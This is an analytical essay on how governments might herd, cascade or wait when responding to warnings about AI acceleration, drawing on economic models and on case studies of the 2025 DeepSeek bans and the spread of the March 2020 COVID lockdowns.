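Private evidence can build up while governments wait. Caplin and Leahy (1994), in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, describe this in three stages. People first carry on with their routines, and what they know stays private. Eventually some know enough to change course, which reveals their information to everyone else. The others then respond. Caplin and Leahy apply the model to industrial investment and suggest it could also describe bank runs and political upheavals.

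The 20% example shows how sudden this might be. Suppose the 21 governments have equal costs and each receives a new independent signal every month. For simplicity, assume they don't deliberately wait for one another. In the first month, no government can put the probability that the danger is real above 37%, so none acts. In the second month, any government with two alarming signals raises its estimate to 58% and acts. About ten governments do so at once if the danger is real, and about two if it isn't. By the third month, the rest can tell from the number of restrictions whether the danger is probably real.

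In this example, the ten governments that moved together after a month of inaction each acted on their own evidence, although an observer might suspect panic or copying. Governments failed to learn from one another during the month before, when none of them acted. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, incorrect cascades don't occur in Caplin and Leahy's model, because firms keep receiving signals until they essentially know the truth. Governments that all rely on the same few laboratories are in a worse position, because they could receive the same mistaken signal two months running and overreact together.

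Zhang (1997), in *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, offers a different explanation for a sudden rush. People choose between two investments, and each knows how good their own information is but not how good anyone else's is. Waiting reduces the payoff, and the best-informed person has the least to learn from others, so that person invests first. Everyone else infers that the first investor is the best informed and copies immediately. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the whole cascade therefore rests on one person's information.

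Other countries might react this way if Britain suddenly imposed restrictions. They might assume that its testing institute, AISI, had found something, whatever Britain's actual reason. But the prediction of a cascade is less general than Zhang thought. Cartwright (2015) showed in *Strategic delay and information cascades* that a cascade occurs only if the cost of investing is relatively high or low. In the corrected equilibrium, people still delay, but they don't necessarily all copy the first mover.

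Knowing less can also be an advantage in a waiting game. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Aghamolla in which some people choose to stay imperfectly informed even when information is free, because this encourages others to act sooner. A country might similarly hesitate to build an evaluator if other countries would then wait for it to act first. There is no evidence that any government has reasoned this way about AI.

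*The Right Choice at the Right Time* (Sgroi, 2000) reports an experiment that supports the idea that well-informed people move first. The 54 subjects tried to guess which of two urns the experimenters had used, and the prize for a correct answer shrank every minute. Each subject drew two balls. Two of the same colour made one urn 80% likely, while one of each colour gave no information. Nearly everyone with a mixed draw waited, and almost all the first movers had drawn two of the same colour. Games ended within two or three rounds. Most herds chose the right urn, and one chose the wrong urn.

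Sgroi then began revealing the correct answer after each game. Many subjects who learned they had followed a majority into a mistake waited longer in later games, though they had no good reason to. Governments that had joined a needless restriction might also be slow to respond to the next warning. But the subjects had to pick an urn by the fifteenth round to win anything, while a government can put off a decision on AI indefinitely.

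### Silence and dismissal

A silent government may have ignored a warning, found it weak, been alarmed but below its threshold for acting, or passed that threshold and be waiting for another government. Wagner (2018) studies a model with this kind of ambiguity, in which the time someone waits gives others a noisy signal of how valuable they think an investment is.

How much a government should infer from another's silence depends on what the other would have done if it were worried. In the two-government example, a government whose estimate is 70% should lower it only to 64% when the other doesn't act, because the other would have waited about half the time even if its signal were alarming. If worried governments always acted immediately, the same silence would lower the estimate to 50%. It is therefore a mistake to treat silence as a judgment against the warning whenever others have reason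 to wait. In Zhang's model, silence shows only that nobody is well enough informed to have moved yet, which isn't evidence for or against the warning.

An explicit dismissal, especially by a well-informed state, can do much more than a long silence to stop other governments from acting. Suppose a government whose signal is right 70% of the time announces that it has examined the evidence and found no danger. If others believe this, they can treat the announcement as a reassuring signal, and a government that put the probability of danger at 70% would lower it to 50%. If the dismissal comes from a state whose assessments are right 85% of the time, the estimate falls to 29%. The government would then need two more alarming signals of its own to get back above the 65% threshold.

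A government with a threshold of 65% could decline to restrict AI while thinking that the danger was more likely than not, so its refusal wouldn't show that it had found no danger. A country that hosts the laboratories would bear much of the economic cost of restrictions, so its C is probably high, although its L may be high too because its restrictions would do the most good. The American dismissals of 2026 are ambiguous for this reason, and other governments shouldn't assume that they all reflect reassuring test results.

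A dismissal also gives other governments less reason to wait for the state that made it. If ten countries are waiting to see what Washington does, a firm refusal lowers their estimate of the danger but also makes further delay less useful. Those whose own evidence still justifies action may as well act. Silence gives them a reason to keep waiting, because Washington might still act next month.

### When waiting is sensible

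Waiting may still be the right decision. Restrictions can do lasting damage, and a government that expects better evidence soon has a good reason not to commit early. Laboratory results give this some support. *A comparison of endogenous and exogenous timing in a social learning experiment* found that pairs who could choose when to decide made more accurate predictions than pairs who decided in a fixed order, although it also found strategic delay.

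In the earlier example, the government has a 20% prior, an alarming signal and L = 4C. The signal raises its estimated probability of danger to 37%, at which acting immediately has an expected gain of 0.84C compared with never acting. Suppose that in a year it will learn for certain whether the danger is real, and that if it is real, there is some chance that acting then will be too late. Waiting is better if that chance is below 43%, so even a fairly high risk of being late can be worth taking when the evidence will be conclusive.

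The case for waiting is much weaker if the government can expect only one more signal that is right 70% of the time. A second alarm would strengthen its reasons to act, and a reassuring signal would return its estimate to 20%, exactly its threshold for acting. Neither result would make acting a mistake, so the extra signal can't improve the decision, and any chance of being too late makes waiting worse. Officials who recommend waiting for better evidence should therefore be able to say what evidence they expect and how reliable it will probably be.

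A government that waits to learn from what other governments do will learn almost nothing if they are all waiting too. If twenty governments each acted on their own signals, their actions would together provide nearly conclusive evidence. Each government's decision to wait looks reasonable on its own, but together those decisions prevent that evidence from appearing.

A government that waits also assumes that it can act later but can't undo what it does now. In Hyndman and Bogachan's *An experiment of social learning with endogenous timing*, players could reverse the safe choice but not the risky one, and they did delay. With AI, acting may be easier to reverse than waiting. A government could repeal a one-year restriction on a particular use, with some damage, but it might not be able to reverse a loss of control over an AI system. If a temporary measure is enough to prevent the harm, C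 is lower and so is the action threshold.

Waiting can also become less valuable when there is an advantage to going first. Mason and Weeds (2003) found that when firms consider an irreversible investment, the prospect of a rival moving first reduces the value of waiting and may eliminate it. A government that wants its reporting rules to become the international standard might have a similar reason to move early, but one that mainly wants to attract AI companies might rush to promise light regulation.

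Some evidence on AI acceleration will improve with time, as companies release new models and outside evaluators test them. But governments are unlikely to get the companies' internal data just by waiting. A government can reasonably wait before restricting AI research, but it has much less reason to delay requiring companies to share the information that would help it decide.

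## Other reasons governments act alike, and how to tell them apart

When several governments restrict AI within a few weeks, a cascade is only one possible explanation. Some ministers may fear standing alone, and others may be responding to a rival's new rules or an ally's pressure. The governments may also have reacted separately to the same news. The cause matters in practice. For example, sharing evidence could correct a mistaken cascade but would do little to sway ministers who already think a policy is wrong and follow it anyway.

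### The fear of being wrong alone

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who ignore what they know and mimic other managers to protect their reputations. Economists call this reputational herding. The model can also be applied to two ministers who decide in turn whether to restrict AI. Each is equally likely to be able or inept, and nobody, including the minister, knows which. An able minister reads the evidence correctly 90% of the time, while an inept one does no better than a coin toss. On average, a minister's reading is therefore right 70% of the time, the same accuracy as the signals in the earlier examples. There is a 50% chance that the danger is real. Voters eventually learn whether it was, and judge each minister's ability by what both ministers did.

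The original model also assumes that able people tend to make the same mistakes. They "observe a piece of the same truth" (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*), so if that truth misleads one, it misleads the others too. Inept people err at random. A shared mistake is therefore weaker evidence of ineptitude than a lone one, because two able ministers could both have made it.

If voters assume that both ministers follow their own evidence, they will judge the second one as follows.

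| Outcome | Probability that the second minister is able |
| --- | --- |
| Both ministers were right | 66% |
| Only the second was right | 60% |
| Both were wrong | 33% |
| Only the second was wrong | 7% |

Suppose the first minister restricts AI and the second has evidence that it is safe. The two signals cancel, so she thinks the danger is 50% likely. If she refuses to restrict, voters will rate her at 60% or 7%, an average of 33%. If she restricts, they will rate her at 66% or 33%, an average of about 50%. She is better off restricting AI too, although the evidence gives her no more reason to do so than not to.

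Voters may realize that the second minister would have imposed restrictions regardless of her evidence. They then learn nothing about her ability from her decision, so their rating of her stays at 50%, which is better than the 33% she could expect from refusing. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, describe this as preserving the fog around a manager's ability. They add that the first manager also gains, because the imitator gives her cover, and that in a longer sequence everyone copies the first. If the first manager's evidence is 70% accurate, the whole herd would be wrong 30% of the time, about twice as often as in an ordinary cascade.

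Scharfstein and Stein thought this result required able people to tend to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that it generally doesn't. Suppose that all mistakes are independent but the initial probability of danger is 60% instead of 50%. The second minister's reassuring evidence alone would lower her estimate to 39%, but the first minister's restriction brings it back to 60%. Whatever the first minister did, voters will think she is 64% likely to be able if she turns out to be right and 17% if she is wrong. She is more likely to be right if she restricts, so her expected rating is 45% if she does and 36% if she refuses. But if restriction is justified only when the probability of danger is at least 65%, a minister who cared only about the consequences would refuse.

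In a cascade, the copier believes the evidence favours following the others. A minister who herds to protect her reputation may privately think the policy is a mistake, but she might fear being blamed for being the only one to ignore a danger that every neighbouring government had seen. If no government had acted, she could say that nobody saw it coming. Fear of being blamed alone can also deter her from being the only one to impose a costly restriction, so reputational herding can sustain inaction as well as overreaction.

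The model fits AI policy imperfectly, because it assumes that voters eventually learn the truth whatever ministers do. If governments restrict AI and no disaster follows, voters can't easily tell whether the restriction was needless or successful, whereas a disaster after inaction would be obvious. This difference might make ministers favour restriction, but the economic costs of restriction appear sooner, possibly before the next election.

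Ministers can also make the same mistake without watching one another. *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* describes managers who choose what the stock market expects, even when they have better information, because they care about the current share price. The 1996 paper finds that this wastes more information than herding among firms that simply maximise profits. Ministers in twenty countries could likewise restrict AI against their own experts' advice because voters in each country expected it.

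### Competition and pressure

Political scientists use the term policy diffusion when one government's choices depend systematically on the earlier choices of others. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, identify four ways this can happen: learning, competition, coercion and emulation. A cascade is a form of learning, because other governments' decisions change what a government believes. Competition and coercion change what a government stands to gain or lose, even if its beliefs stay the same.

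A country that restricts AI alone may lose companies and researchers to countries that don't. Suppose a government gains 3 from restricting but loses 5 multiplied by the share of its rivals that remain unrestricted. With 20 rivals, it gains overall only if more than eight of them have already restricted. No government wants to be the first to restrict, or the first to stop once all have, so both outcomes are stable, although every government is better off when all restrict. Governments in this example can therefore act alike without learning anything about the danger from one another.

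American cities show evidence of this kind of competition. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tracked the adoption of three kinds of antismoking law in the 675 largest cities from 1975 to 2000. A city that restricted smoking might lose restaurant customers to nearby places where people could still smoke. They measured this risk by comparing the population of unrestricted cities within ten miles with the city's own. When this ratio was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the city would adopt a law that year were 33% lower.

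Competition can also lead governments to speed up AI development together. Simmons and colleagues describe how countries with similarly strict regulations can keep them in place until one country loosens its rules. The others then follow for fear of losing investment and jobs, whether looser rules really attract business or investors merely believe they do. If one country exempts its laboratories from safety rules and offers them cheap power, others may match the offer, though each government might still think the safety rules were sensible.

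Military competition could have a stronger effect. An official who believes that AI will soon improve itself may conclude that the first country to get there will gain a lasting military advantage. An acceleration warning then becomes a reason to spend more, even if it was meant to persuade governments to slow down. If a rival restricts its own laboratories, the official may see a chance to overtake it. A shared restriction is possible, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

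Pressure from a powerful state can also make policies look alike. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls in March 2023, after months of American lobbying. From the dates alone, the two governments might appear to have independently come to share Washington's assessment of the risk. Simmons and colleagues say that anyone claiming coercion needs to identify who applied the pressure, show that they favoured the policy, and explain how they influenced the weaker country. They also include softer influence, such as a powerful country's central place in the networks where officials discuss policy.

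### Imitating a leader or a peer

Shipan and Volden distinguish learning, which focuses on an action and its result, from imitation, which focuses on who took the action. Someone who avoids a hot burner after watching another person touch it is learning, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because his older brother did is imitating. Similarly, a small country might adopt Britain's AI rules because it wants to resemble Britain, without asking whether the rules work.

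Shipan and Volden tested for imitation by checking whether a city's nearest larger neighbour already had the same law. When they left out the other types of diffusion, a city was three times as likely to adopt the law if that neighbour had it. Once they allowed for learning, competition and state laws, it was only about 1.6 times as likely. Much of what had looked like imitation was probably learning, including learning from that larger neighbour. The imitation effect also roughly halved when they used the neighbour's laws from two years earlier, while the effects of learning and competition lasted longer.

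They measure learning indirectly, by the share of a state's population already living under such laws, because cities can learn more when more people have tried a policy. A 10% increase in that share went with 49% higher odds of adoption. The measure is reasonable for antismoking laws, which later studies found effective and few cities repealed. It would be much weaker for AI restrictions, since governments might watch one for years without learning whether it had prevented anything.

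Larger cities learned more from others, which Shipan and Volden attribute to their bigger and more professional governments. Larger cities also imitated less, because other cities already saw them as leaders. If the same is true of countries, small ones without their own AI evaluator may be especially likely to copy a prominent neighbour.

Governments can also learn selectively. Simmons and colleagues describe work by Lee and Strang on rich countries that cut public-sector employment in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments responded to evidence that cuts helped the economy and largely ignored evidence that bigger public sectors helped it, because influential economists had already made cuts the accepted solution. Countries that copy a norm may also do little to put it into practice. In another study that Simmons and colleagues cite, many developing countries ratified international treaties on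 welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Counting the signatories to an AI safety pledge could therefore overstate how many governments had changed their policies.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Governments may also act alike because of a common shock, an event that affects many of them at once. Devenow and Welch (1996) make the same point about investors, who may all buy the same stock simply because they received similar information. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this spurious herding and warn that it may be impossible to distinguish from real herding in practice.

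The economist Charles Manski described a more general version of this difficulty in 1993 and called it the reflection problem. Someone who sees a person and their mirror image move together, but knows nothing about mirrors, can't tell from the movements which one causes the other to move. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, an earlier version of that work, Manski asks when data on behaviour can show that people are more likely to do something because others in their group do it.

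Suppose each government sets the strictness of its AI rules equal to its own evidence of danger plus half the group's average strictness. The group's average strictness is then twice its average evidence, so each government's strictness equals its own evidence plus the group's average evidence.

Suppose instead that governments ignore one another's rules but share their evidence in private briefings. Each sets the strictness of its rules equal to its own evidence plus the group's average. The resulting numbers are exactly the same as before, so a researcher with perfect data on every government's evidence and rules still couldn't tell whether governments had copied one another.

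Researchers also need to know beforehand which countries each government watches. If they assume that governments watch whichever countries behave like them, they will find copying even where there is none. Manski found that copying is easier to identify when the characteristics that define a group are moderately related to those that directly affect its members' behaviour. It is hard to identify when the two sets are unrelated or when one completely determines the other. European Union members, for example, watch one another closely but also share much of their law, so either could explain similar decisions.

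Timing can help identify copying, because no government can copy a decision that hasn't happened yet. But a slow ministry may take three weeks to respond to news that a faster one acted on in three days, and so look like a follower even if it never noticed the other's decision.

### Four tests

No single observation can prove that a herd is a cascade, but four tests can make some explanations more or less likely.

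1. Does a government's decision track other governments' choices after allowing for its own evidence? If not, copying is unlikely. If so, it matters which governments it tracks. Simmons and colleagues suggest that competition should follow trade and investment rivalries, while coercion should follow dependence on a powerful state. Learning should follow successful policies, and emulation should follow cultural ties or the advice of shared experts. This test needs many countries and a good measure of each one's evidence. Sebhatu and colleagues applied a version of it to the OECD lockdowns of March 2020.

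2. Do officials cite foreign decisions? Cabinet papers from before the decision are better evidence than a press conference afterwards. A minister may mention other countries to defend something she had already decided, or avoid mentioning them because she wants to appear independent.

3. Do later adopters have weaker evidence? In the simple model with p = 0.7 and a real danger, both governments that set off a cascade of restrictions had alarming signals, but about 30% of the governments that join it have reassuring ones. Reputational herding and imitation can produce the same pattern, so this test mainly helps to rule out independent decisions.

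4. Do small new public facts reverse the herd? Bikhchandani and Sharma note that cascades break easily because they rest on little information. In the simple model, a public finding as strong as one government's private signal would lower the probability of danger from 84.5% to 70%. A government with a reassuring signal of its own would then put it at 50% and follow that signal again. A herd caused by competition should survive such a finding. So might a cascade among governments that mistook each copied decision for new evidence.

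Identifying reputational herding requires a further test. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Kubik, Solomon and Hong (1999) examined whether herding among analysts varied with concern for their careers. The equivalent test for governments would compare ministers who could easily lose their jobs with ministers in secure positions who had similar evidence.

### The restrictions on DeepSeek

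DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its chatbot was the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea restricted it within the next three weeks. Their concerns were privacy and security, so the episode is weak evidence of how governments respond to acceleration warnings. It is still useful for trying out the tests, because the dates and official reasons are public.

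| Government | Date in 2025 | Restriction | Legal basis | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 30 January | The privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation | DeepSeek gave inadequate answers about its data practices and said that European law did not apply to it |
| Taiwan | 31 January, with a cabinet announcement on 3 February | A ban on use by public bodies and critical infrastructure | Rules from 2019 on products that endanger national cybersecurity | Data could leak or cross the border to China |
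| Australia | 4 February | A ban on government systems and devices | A mandatory direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework | An unacceptable security risk, based on a threat and risk analysis |
| South Korea | From 5 February for several ministries, and 15 February for new downloads | Ministries blocked access, and DeepSeek suspended downloads on the privacy regulator's advice | Ministries' own security controls, and the Personal Information Protection Act | Uncertainty about how DeepSeek handled data, then failings in its privacy policy and transfers to third parties |

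The dates are consistent with both copying and a common shock. All four governments faced the same suddenly popular app, whose privacy policy said that it stored users' data in China. On 29 January the security company Wiz also revealed that DeepSeek had left a database containing chat histories open to the internet. Banning the app on office phones caused little disruption because staff could use other chatbots, so governments probably needed only modest evidence to act and could have done so without a foreign example.

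Their earlier behaviour also suggests that they decided independently. Italy's regulator had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, before any other Western country did. Taiwan and Australia had already banned TikTok, another Chinese-owned app, from government devices. American pressure is possible but harder to establish. In January, the US Navy had warned its personnel not to use DeepSeek, but the United States had no government-wide ban for others to copy.

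These four cases can't settle the first test because all four countries restricted DeepSeek. A proper comparison would include countries that considered restricting it and decided not to. The French and Irish privacy regulators questioned DeepSeek the same week as Italy, under the same European law, but did not block it then. Neither Italy's example nor the shared law was enough to make them block it immediately. That is some evidence against a strong cascade among European regulators, though three countries are too few to rule one out.

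The second test has mixed results. The legal grounds in the table all concern domestic rules or risks, and none depends on another country's ban. But South Korea's privacy regulator said in early February that it was consulting its British, French and Irish counterparts. These talks could have passed on evidence, encouraged imitation or helped the regulators coordinate. Australia has not published the threat analysis behind its ban, so outsiders can't tell whether Taiwan's decision influenced it.

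On the third test, South Korea was the last of the four to act against the public app, yet it had some of the strongest evidence. Before downloads stopped, its regulator examined the app and found that it was sending data to a third party. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not fully taken Korean privacy law into account. Italy, by contrast, acted two days after sending its questions, mainly because of DeepSeek's reply. This is the opposite of what one would expect in a cascade. Several Korean ministries, however, blocked the chatbot within about two days, before the regulator had finished its analysis. They may have copied one another, but the interior ministry had also just warned government bodies to be careful with such tools.

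South Korea allowed DeepSeek downloads to resume on 28 April, after the company revised its privacy policy. The revision substantially changed the problem the regulator had identified, so the decision is not evidence that a fragile cascade had broken. Australia and Taiwan kept their bans that spring, but the Korean decision was a poor test of whether minor new information could change their minds, because a better privacy policy would not have addressed their concern about government data reaching China.

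## The spread of lockdowns in March 2020

Only a few governments banned DeepSeek, and the bans caused little disruption. In March 2020, governments around the world closed schools and workplaces to slow COVID-19, accepting severe disruption with little idea of how well the closures would work. Researchers have daily records of what each government did, so the episode is a much better test than the DeepSeek bans of whether frightened and poorly informed governments copy one another.

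### From Wuhan to the rest of the world

| Date in 2020 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 23 January | China seals off the city of Wuhan |
| 30 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international health emergency |
| 28 February | A joint report by the WHO and China praises the Chinese lockdowns and suggests that countries with outbreaks plan for closing schools and workplaces and suspending large gatherings |
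| 4 March | Italy announces that it will close all its schools |
| 9 March | Italy extends its northern lockdown to the whole country |
| 11 March | The WHO calls COVID-19 a pandemic and urges every country to step up its response |
| 16 March | Imperial College London publishes simulations of what different restrictions could achieve |
| 19 March | California issues the first statewide stay-at-home order in the United States |
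| 6 April | Missouri and South Carolina become the last states to issue one |

The WHO's January emergency declaration carried legal duties, yet few governments acted on it. Chatham House's *Coronavirus* (2020) notes that hardly anyone outside the field knew what such a declaration meant. The word "pandemic" has no legal force, but the WHO used it when deaths were rising well beyond China. *Diffusion by Leadership* (Shen and Vega, 2025) reports that 31 countries closed their schools and 46 cancelled public events in the next five days, more than in the previous two and a half months.

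School closures spread fastest. Within 56 days of the first country's decision, 157 countries had closed their schools, 140 of them in the first month. Thirteen countries closed their schools before reporting a case. Workplace closures took 80 days to reach 104 countries. By early April, more than 90 countries, with about half the world's population, had asked or ordered people to stay at home.

### What predicted when a country acted

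In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) asked whether governments had acted on their own assessment of their situation or followed their neighbours. They studied 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. Four of the five measures they charted spread to about 80% of these countries within two weeks in March. The countries differed widely in the age of their populations, the state of their hospitals and the spread of the virus, so the similar timing seemed hard to explain by need alone.

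They modelled school closures, workplace closures, bans on public events, limits on movement within the country, and public information campaigns. A longer version, *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of Covid-19 policies*, acknowledges that information campaigns aren't restrictions. They counted a measure as adopted from the day it applied to the whole country, and left out public transport because only nine countries closed it nationwide. Across the 36 countries and five measures, 180 adoptions were possible, and the data contain 138.

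The study used event-history analysis, which estimates how quickly countries that have not yet adopted a measure do so, and how that rate varies with their circumstances. It measured time from each country's first confirmed case. The main variable of interest was the number of countries in the same United Nations region that had already adopted the same measure. The model also controlled for the country's own death rate, income, tax revenue, inequality, hospital beds, share of older people, urban population and population density. Using confirmed cases instead of deaths did not change the main results.

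Each additional adopter in the region raised a country's rate of adoption by 32% (95% confidence interval 13% to 54%). If a country had a 5% chance of closing its schools on a given day, one additional closure in the region would raise that chance to about 6.6%, and three would raise it to about 11.5%. Sebhatu and colleagues also found this pattern when they analyzed the restrictions separately. A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of adoption.

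They conclude that governments based their decisions on what other countries did. But their results also suggest that governments gave some weight to local needs. Each extra hospital bed per 1,000 people lowered the rate of adoption by about 30%, and densely populated countries acted faster. A government assessing its own risk would probably behave like this, since spare beds give it more time to act and crowding helps a virus spread.

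Stronger democracies were slower to act, mainly in closing schools and workplaces. Each extra point on a 100-point index of electoral democracy lowered the rate at which countries acted by about 6%. A difference of nine points, one standard deviation among the OECD countries, implies a rate about 43% lower. The estimate is very imprecise, and its confidence interval extends almost to no effect.

Democracies also seemed more sensitive to their neighbours. By the published coefficients, one more adopter in the region raised the adoption rate by roughly a fifth in a country one standard deviation below the average democracy score, and by roughly half in a country one standard deviation above it. Sebhatu and colleagues had not expected this. One possible reason is that voters and opposition parties in open societies can more easily ask why the country next door has closed its schools and theirs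 hasn't.

### Copying or reading the same evidence

The number of countries that have adopted a measure can only rise, and in early March deaths, news coverage and public fear were rising too. The model counts days from each country's first case instead of comparing countries on the same calendar date, so 13 March might be the fiftieth day for one country and the tenth for another. Something that alarmed all of Europe on that date could therefore look like an effect of the neighbours' decisions.

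When Sebhatu and colleagues added a variable for the WHO's pandemic declaration, their main results held, but they left it out of the main analysis because it overlapped so much with the counts of earlier adopters. The effect was weaker when they counted adopters across the whole OECD instead of only the region. If a single worldwide shock fully explained adoption, the wider count should have predicted it about as well as the regional one. A regional factor therefore probably contributed, but it may have been the virus itself.

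In early March, a country's own case and death counts were a poor guide because tests were scarce and a death usually reflected an infection from about three weeks earlier. If cases double every three days, a country two weeks behind Italy has about one twenty-fifth as many cases. Its officials could learn more about the next two weeks from Italian hospitals than from their own death count. They might reasonably have closed schools even if no other government had done so.

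Neighbouring countries tended to have outbreaks at about the same time, so governments that each responded sensibly to the danger would have acted in regional clusters even without copying each other. The controls that Sebhatu and colleagues list in the main text include a country's own cases and deaths but not its neighbours'. Their 32% could therefore include both copying and reasonable responses to outbreaks next door, which is another example of Manski's reflection problem.

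The regional groups are also rough. The UN classification puts Italy in Southern Europe but France, Austria and Switzerland in Western Europe, so an Italian closure doesn't count as nearby for these three countries, although they all border Italy. Errors like this normally make an effect look smaller than it is, so the true influence of nearby countries, whether through their decisions or their outbreaks, may be larger than 32%.

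Even if governments did copy each other, the cause wasn't necessarily an information cascade. Sebhatu and colleagues suggest that governments may have acted together to avoid looking like laggards, which is reputational herding. The two might look different in principle, because the tenth adopter in a simple cascade adds no information, whereas reputational pressure on a government that hasn't adopted can keep growing as it becomes more isolated. But the model assumes that every additional adopter has the same proportional effect, so it can't show which happened.

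### The WHO and the Imperial College report

Shen and Vega tested the WHO's influence more directly, using data from most of the world. They tracked three measures the WHO had recommended (closing schools, closing workplaces and cancelling public events) and two it had advised against (restricting domestic travel and restricting international travel). A general panic in mid-March should have sped up the adoption of all five.

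In the five days from 11 March, governments adopted the three recommended measures significantly faster than the model's other variables would predict. There was no clear change for the two travel restrictions. The model controlled for how many countries in the region and in the world had already adopted a measure, and both numbers also predicted faster adoption. Rising deaths worldwide sped up adoption too, but a country's capacity to handle an epidemic made no clear difference.

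This is fairly good evidence that the WHO's advice mattered. It isn't decisive, because those five days also came straight after Italy's national lockdown, and many countries had already closed their borders by then.

A government that followed the WHO wasn't reaching an independent view, even if it wasn't copying another government. The WHO's advice wasn't independent of the first country to act, since the February report drew on China's experience. Officials who saw China's lockdown, then the WHO's recommendation, then Italy's lockdown may have thought they had three separate reasons to act when they had fewer. The report did add something new, because the WHO mission had examined the situation in China.

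The Imperial College report appeared on 16 March, too late to explain the first restrictions, since dozens of countries had already closed schools or banned events. In its simulations, suppressing the virus required at least population-wide social distancing, home isolation of cases, and school and university closures. Banning mass gatherings had relatively little effect in the simulations, yet such bans were among the most common measures in the OECD. The report may have had more influence on the stay-at-home orders that followed, because politicians cited it widely.

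*The value conflict between freedom and security* points out that national pandemic plans already included school closures, so two countries could close their schools in the same week because both were following similar plans. Border closures were not in those plans, so they are harder to explain this way.

### Neighbours, languages and parties

Later studies have mostly found the same link between countries' decisions. *Contagious COVID‐19 policies* (Mistur, Givens and Matisoff, 2023) used daily data from 2020, controlled for fixed differences between countries, and found that governments' choices followed those of geographic neighbours, politically similar countries and countries with the same language. A shared outbreak explains the last two less convincingly, since countries with a common language can be thousands of miles apart. But people travel more between such countries and read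 each other's news.

Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025), in *Decision-Making in the Dark*, followed OECD countries until March 2022 and found that governments tended to tighten their restrictions in the days after their neighbours did. Curini gives more detail in *Policy emulation and government intervention*, an article for the economic policy institute IREF arguing that governments restricted too much. A large rise in the neighbours' average strictness had about twice the effect on a country's restrictions as an equally unusual rise in its own deaths. He adds that policies spread from the nearest countries instead of the most successful ones, which counts against the idea that governments were learning what worked. But he mentions controls only for a country's own infections and deaths, so here too governments may have been reacting to their neighbours' outbreaks instead of their neighbours'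 policies.

Curini and colleagues also found stronger copying in countries with weaker institutions, as one would expect if governments with little reliable information of their own depend more on others. This is hard to reconcile with Sebhatu and colleagues' finding that stronger democracies were more sensitive to their neighbours, because strong democracies tend to have good institutions. The two studies measure different things, and Sebhatu and colleagues had only ten weeks of data from countries that are nearly all quite democratic, so the later result from Curini and colleagues is probably more reliable. Sebhatu and colleagues also found that stronger democracies responded more slowly and less strictly, whereas researchers at Binghamton University found that democracies with several layers of government responded most stringently.

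Lockdown policies look less uniform in a wider sample. *The 'Great Lockdown' and its Determinants*, by Ferraresi, Kotsogiannis and colleagues, covers more than 130 countries and finds that governments facing similar epidemics chose very different lockdown strategies, and that political and economic conditions help explain the timing and severity. So even if many governments watched one another, they didn't all adopt the same policy.

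American states are a useful comparison because they share a federal government, national news and open borders. All 50 governors declared emergencies within days of each other in mid-March. *Coronavirus policies spread quickly across the U.S*, a Good Authority article by political scientists, reports that 45 states soon had full or partial stay-at-home policies. It suggests that this spread looked more like imitation and harmful competition than learning.

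But governors acted at different times, and their party was a large part of the reason. Tennessee and Kentucky reported their first cases a day apart, on 5 and 6 March. *Pandemic Politics*, by Adolph, Amano and colleagues, recounts that Kentucky's Democratic governor declared an emergency at once and closed bars and restaurants ten days later. Tennessee's Republican governor waited a week to declare an emergency and didn't close bars and restaurants until 22 March. Adolph and colleagues also compared all the states, accounting for case numbers and neighbouring states' responses, and found that those with Republican governors and more Trump voters acted later (University of Washington, *Republican governors delayed key COVID-19 social distancing measures*, 2020).

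*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* examines over 700 state policies from the past seven decades. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had done so. Since then, political alignment has been a better predictor, and COVID-19 policies followed a similar pattern. Nearby outbreaks can't easily explain why policies spread along party lines. Governors may have trusted evidence more when it came from their own party, or governors of the same party may have wanted the same things and acted alike without copying each other.

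### Sweden's choice

Sweden relied mainly on advice. It kept schools open for younger children and never ordered the whole population to stay at home. Sebhatu and colleagues chart how quickly OECD countries adopted four of the measures nationwide. Sweden appears on only one of the charts. Neighbouring Denmark closed its schools in mid-March. *Implementing social distancing policy measures in the battle against the coronavirus*, a plan for a study of the two countries, describes their responses as markedly different.

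The Swedish government had seen the same deaths in Italy, the same WHO declaration and the same closures in neighbouring countries, but it did not lock down. These events were therefore not enough to make every government lock down. Governments may still have tended to follow their neighbours on average, since one exception among 36 countries is compatible with quite strong herding.

Other governments could not conclude from Sweden's decision not to lock down that it had private data showing the virus to be mild. A government that breaks from a herd may have unusually strong evidence, but Sweden had several other possible reasons. The independent public health agency leading its response doubted that a country could sustain strict measures for long, and the law gave ministers limited power to confine people in peacetime. Other governments could still learn that competent officials had read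 much the same public evidence and reached a different conclusion, which should have made them less confident that their own agreement settled the matter.

Sweden's choice also gave other countries evidence of what happened in a rich European country without a full lockdown. By the summer of 2020, Sweden had recorded roughly five times as many COVID-19 deaths per head as Denmark. Over the next two years, the gap in overall deaths narrowed considerably. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a lockdown, since many Swedes reduced their contacts voluntarily and the two countries differed in other ways, including how well they protected care homes.

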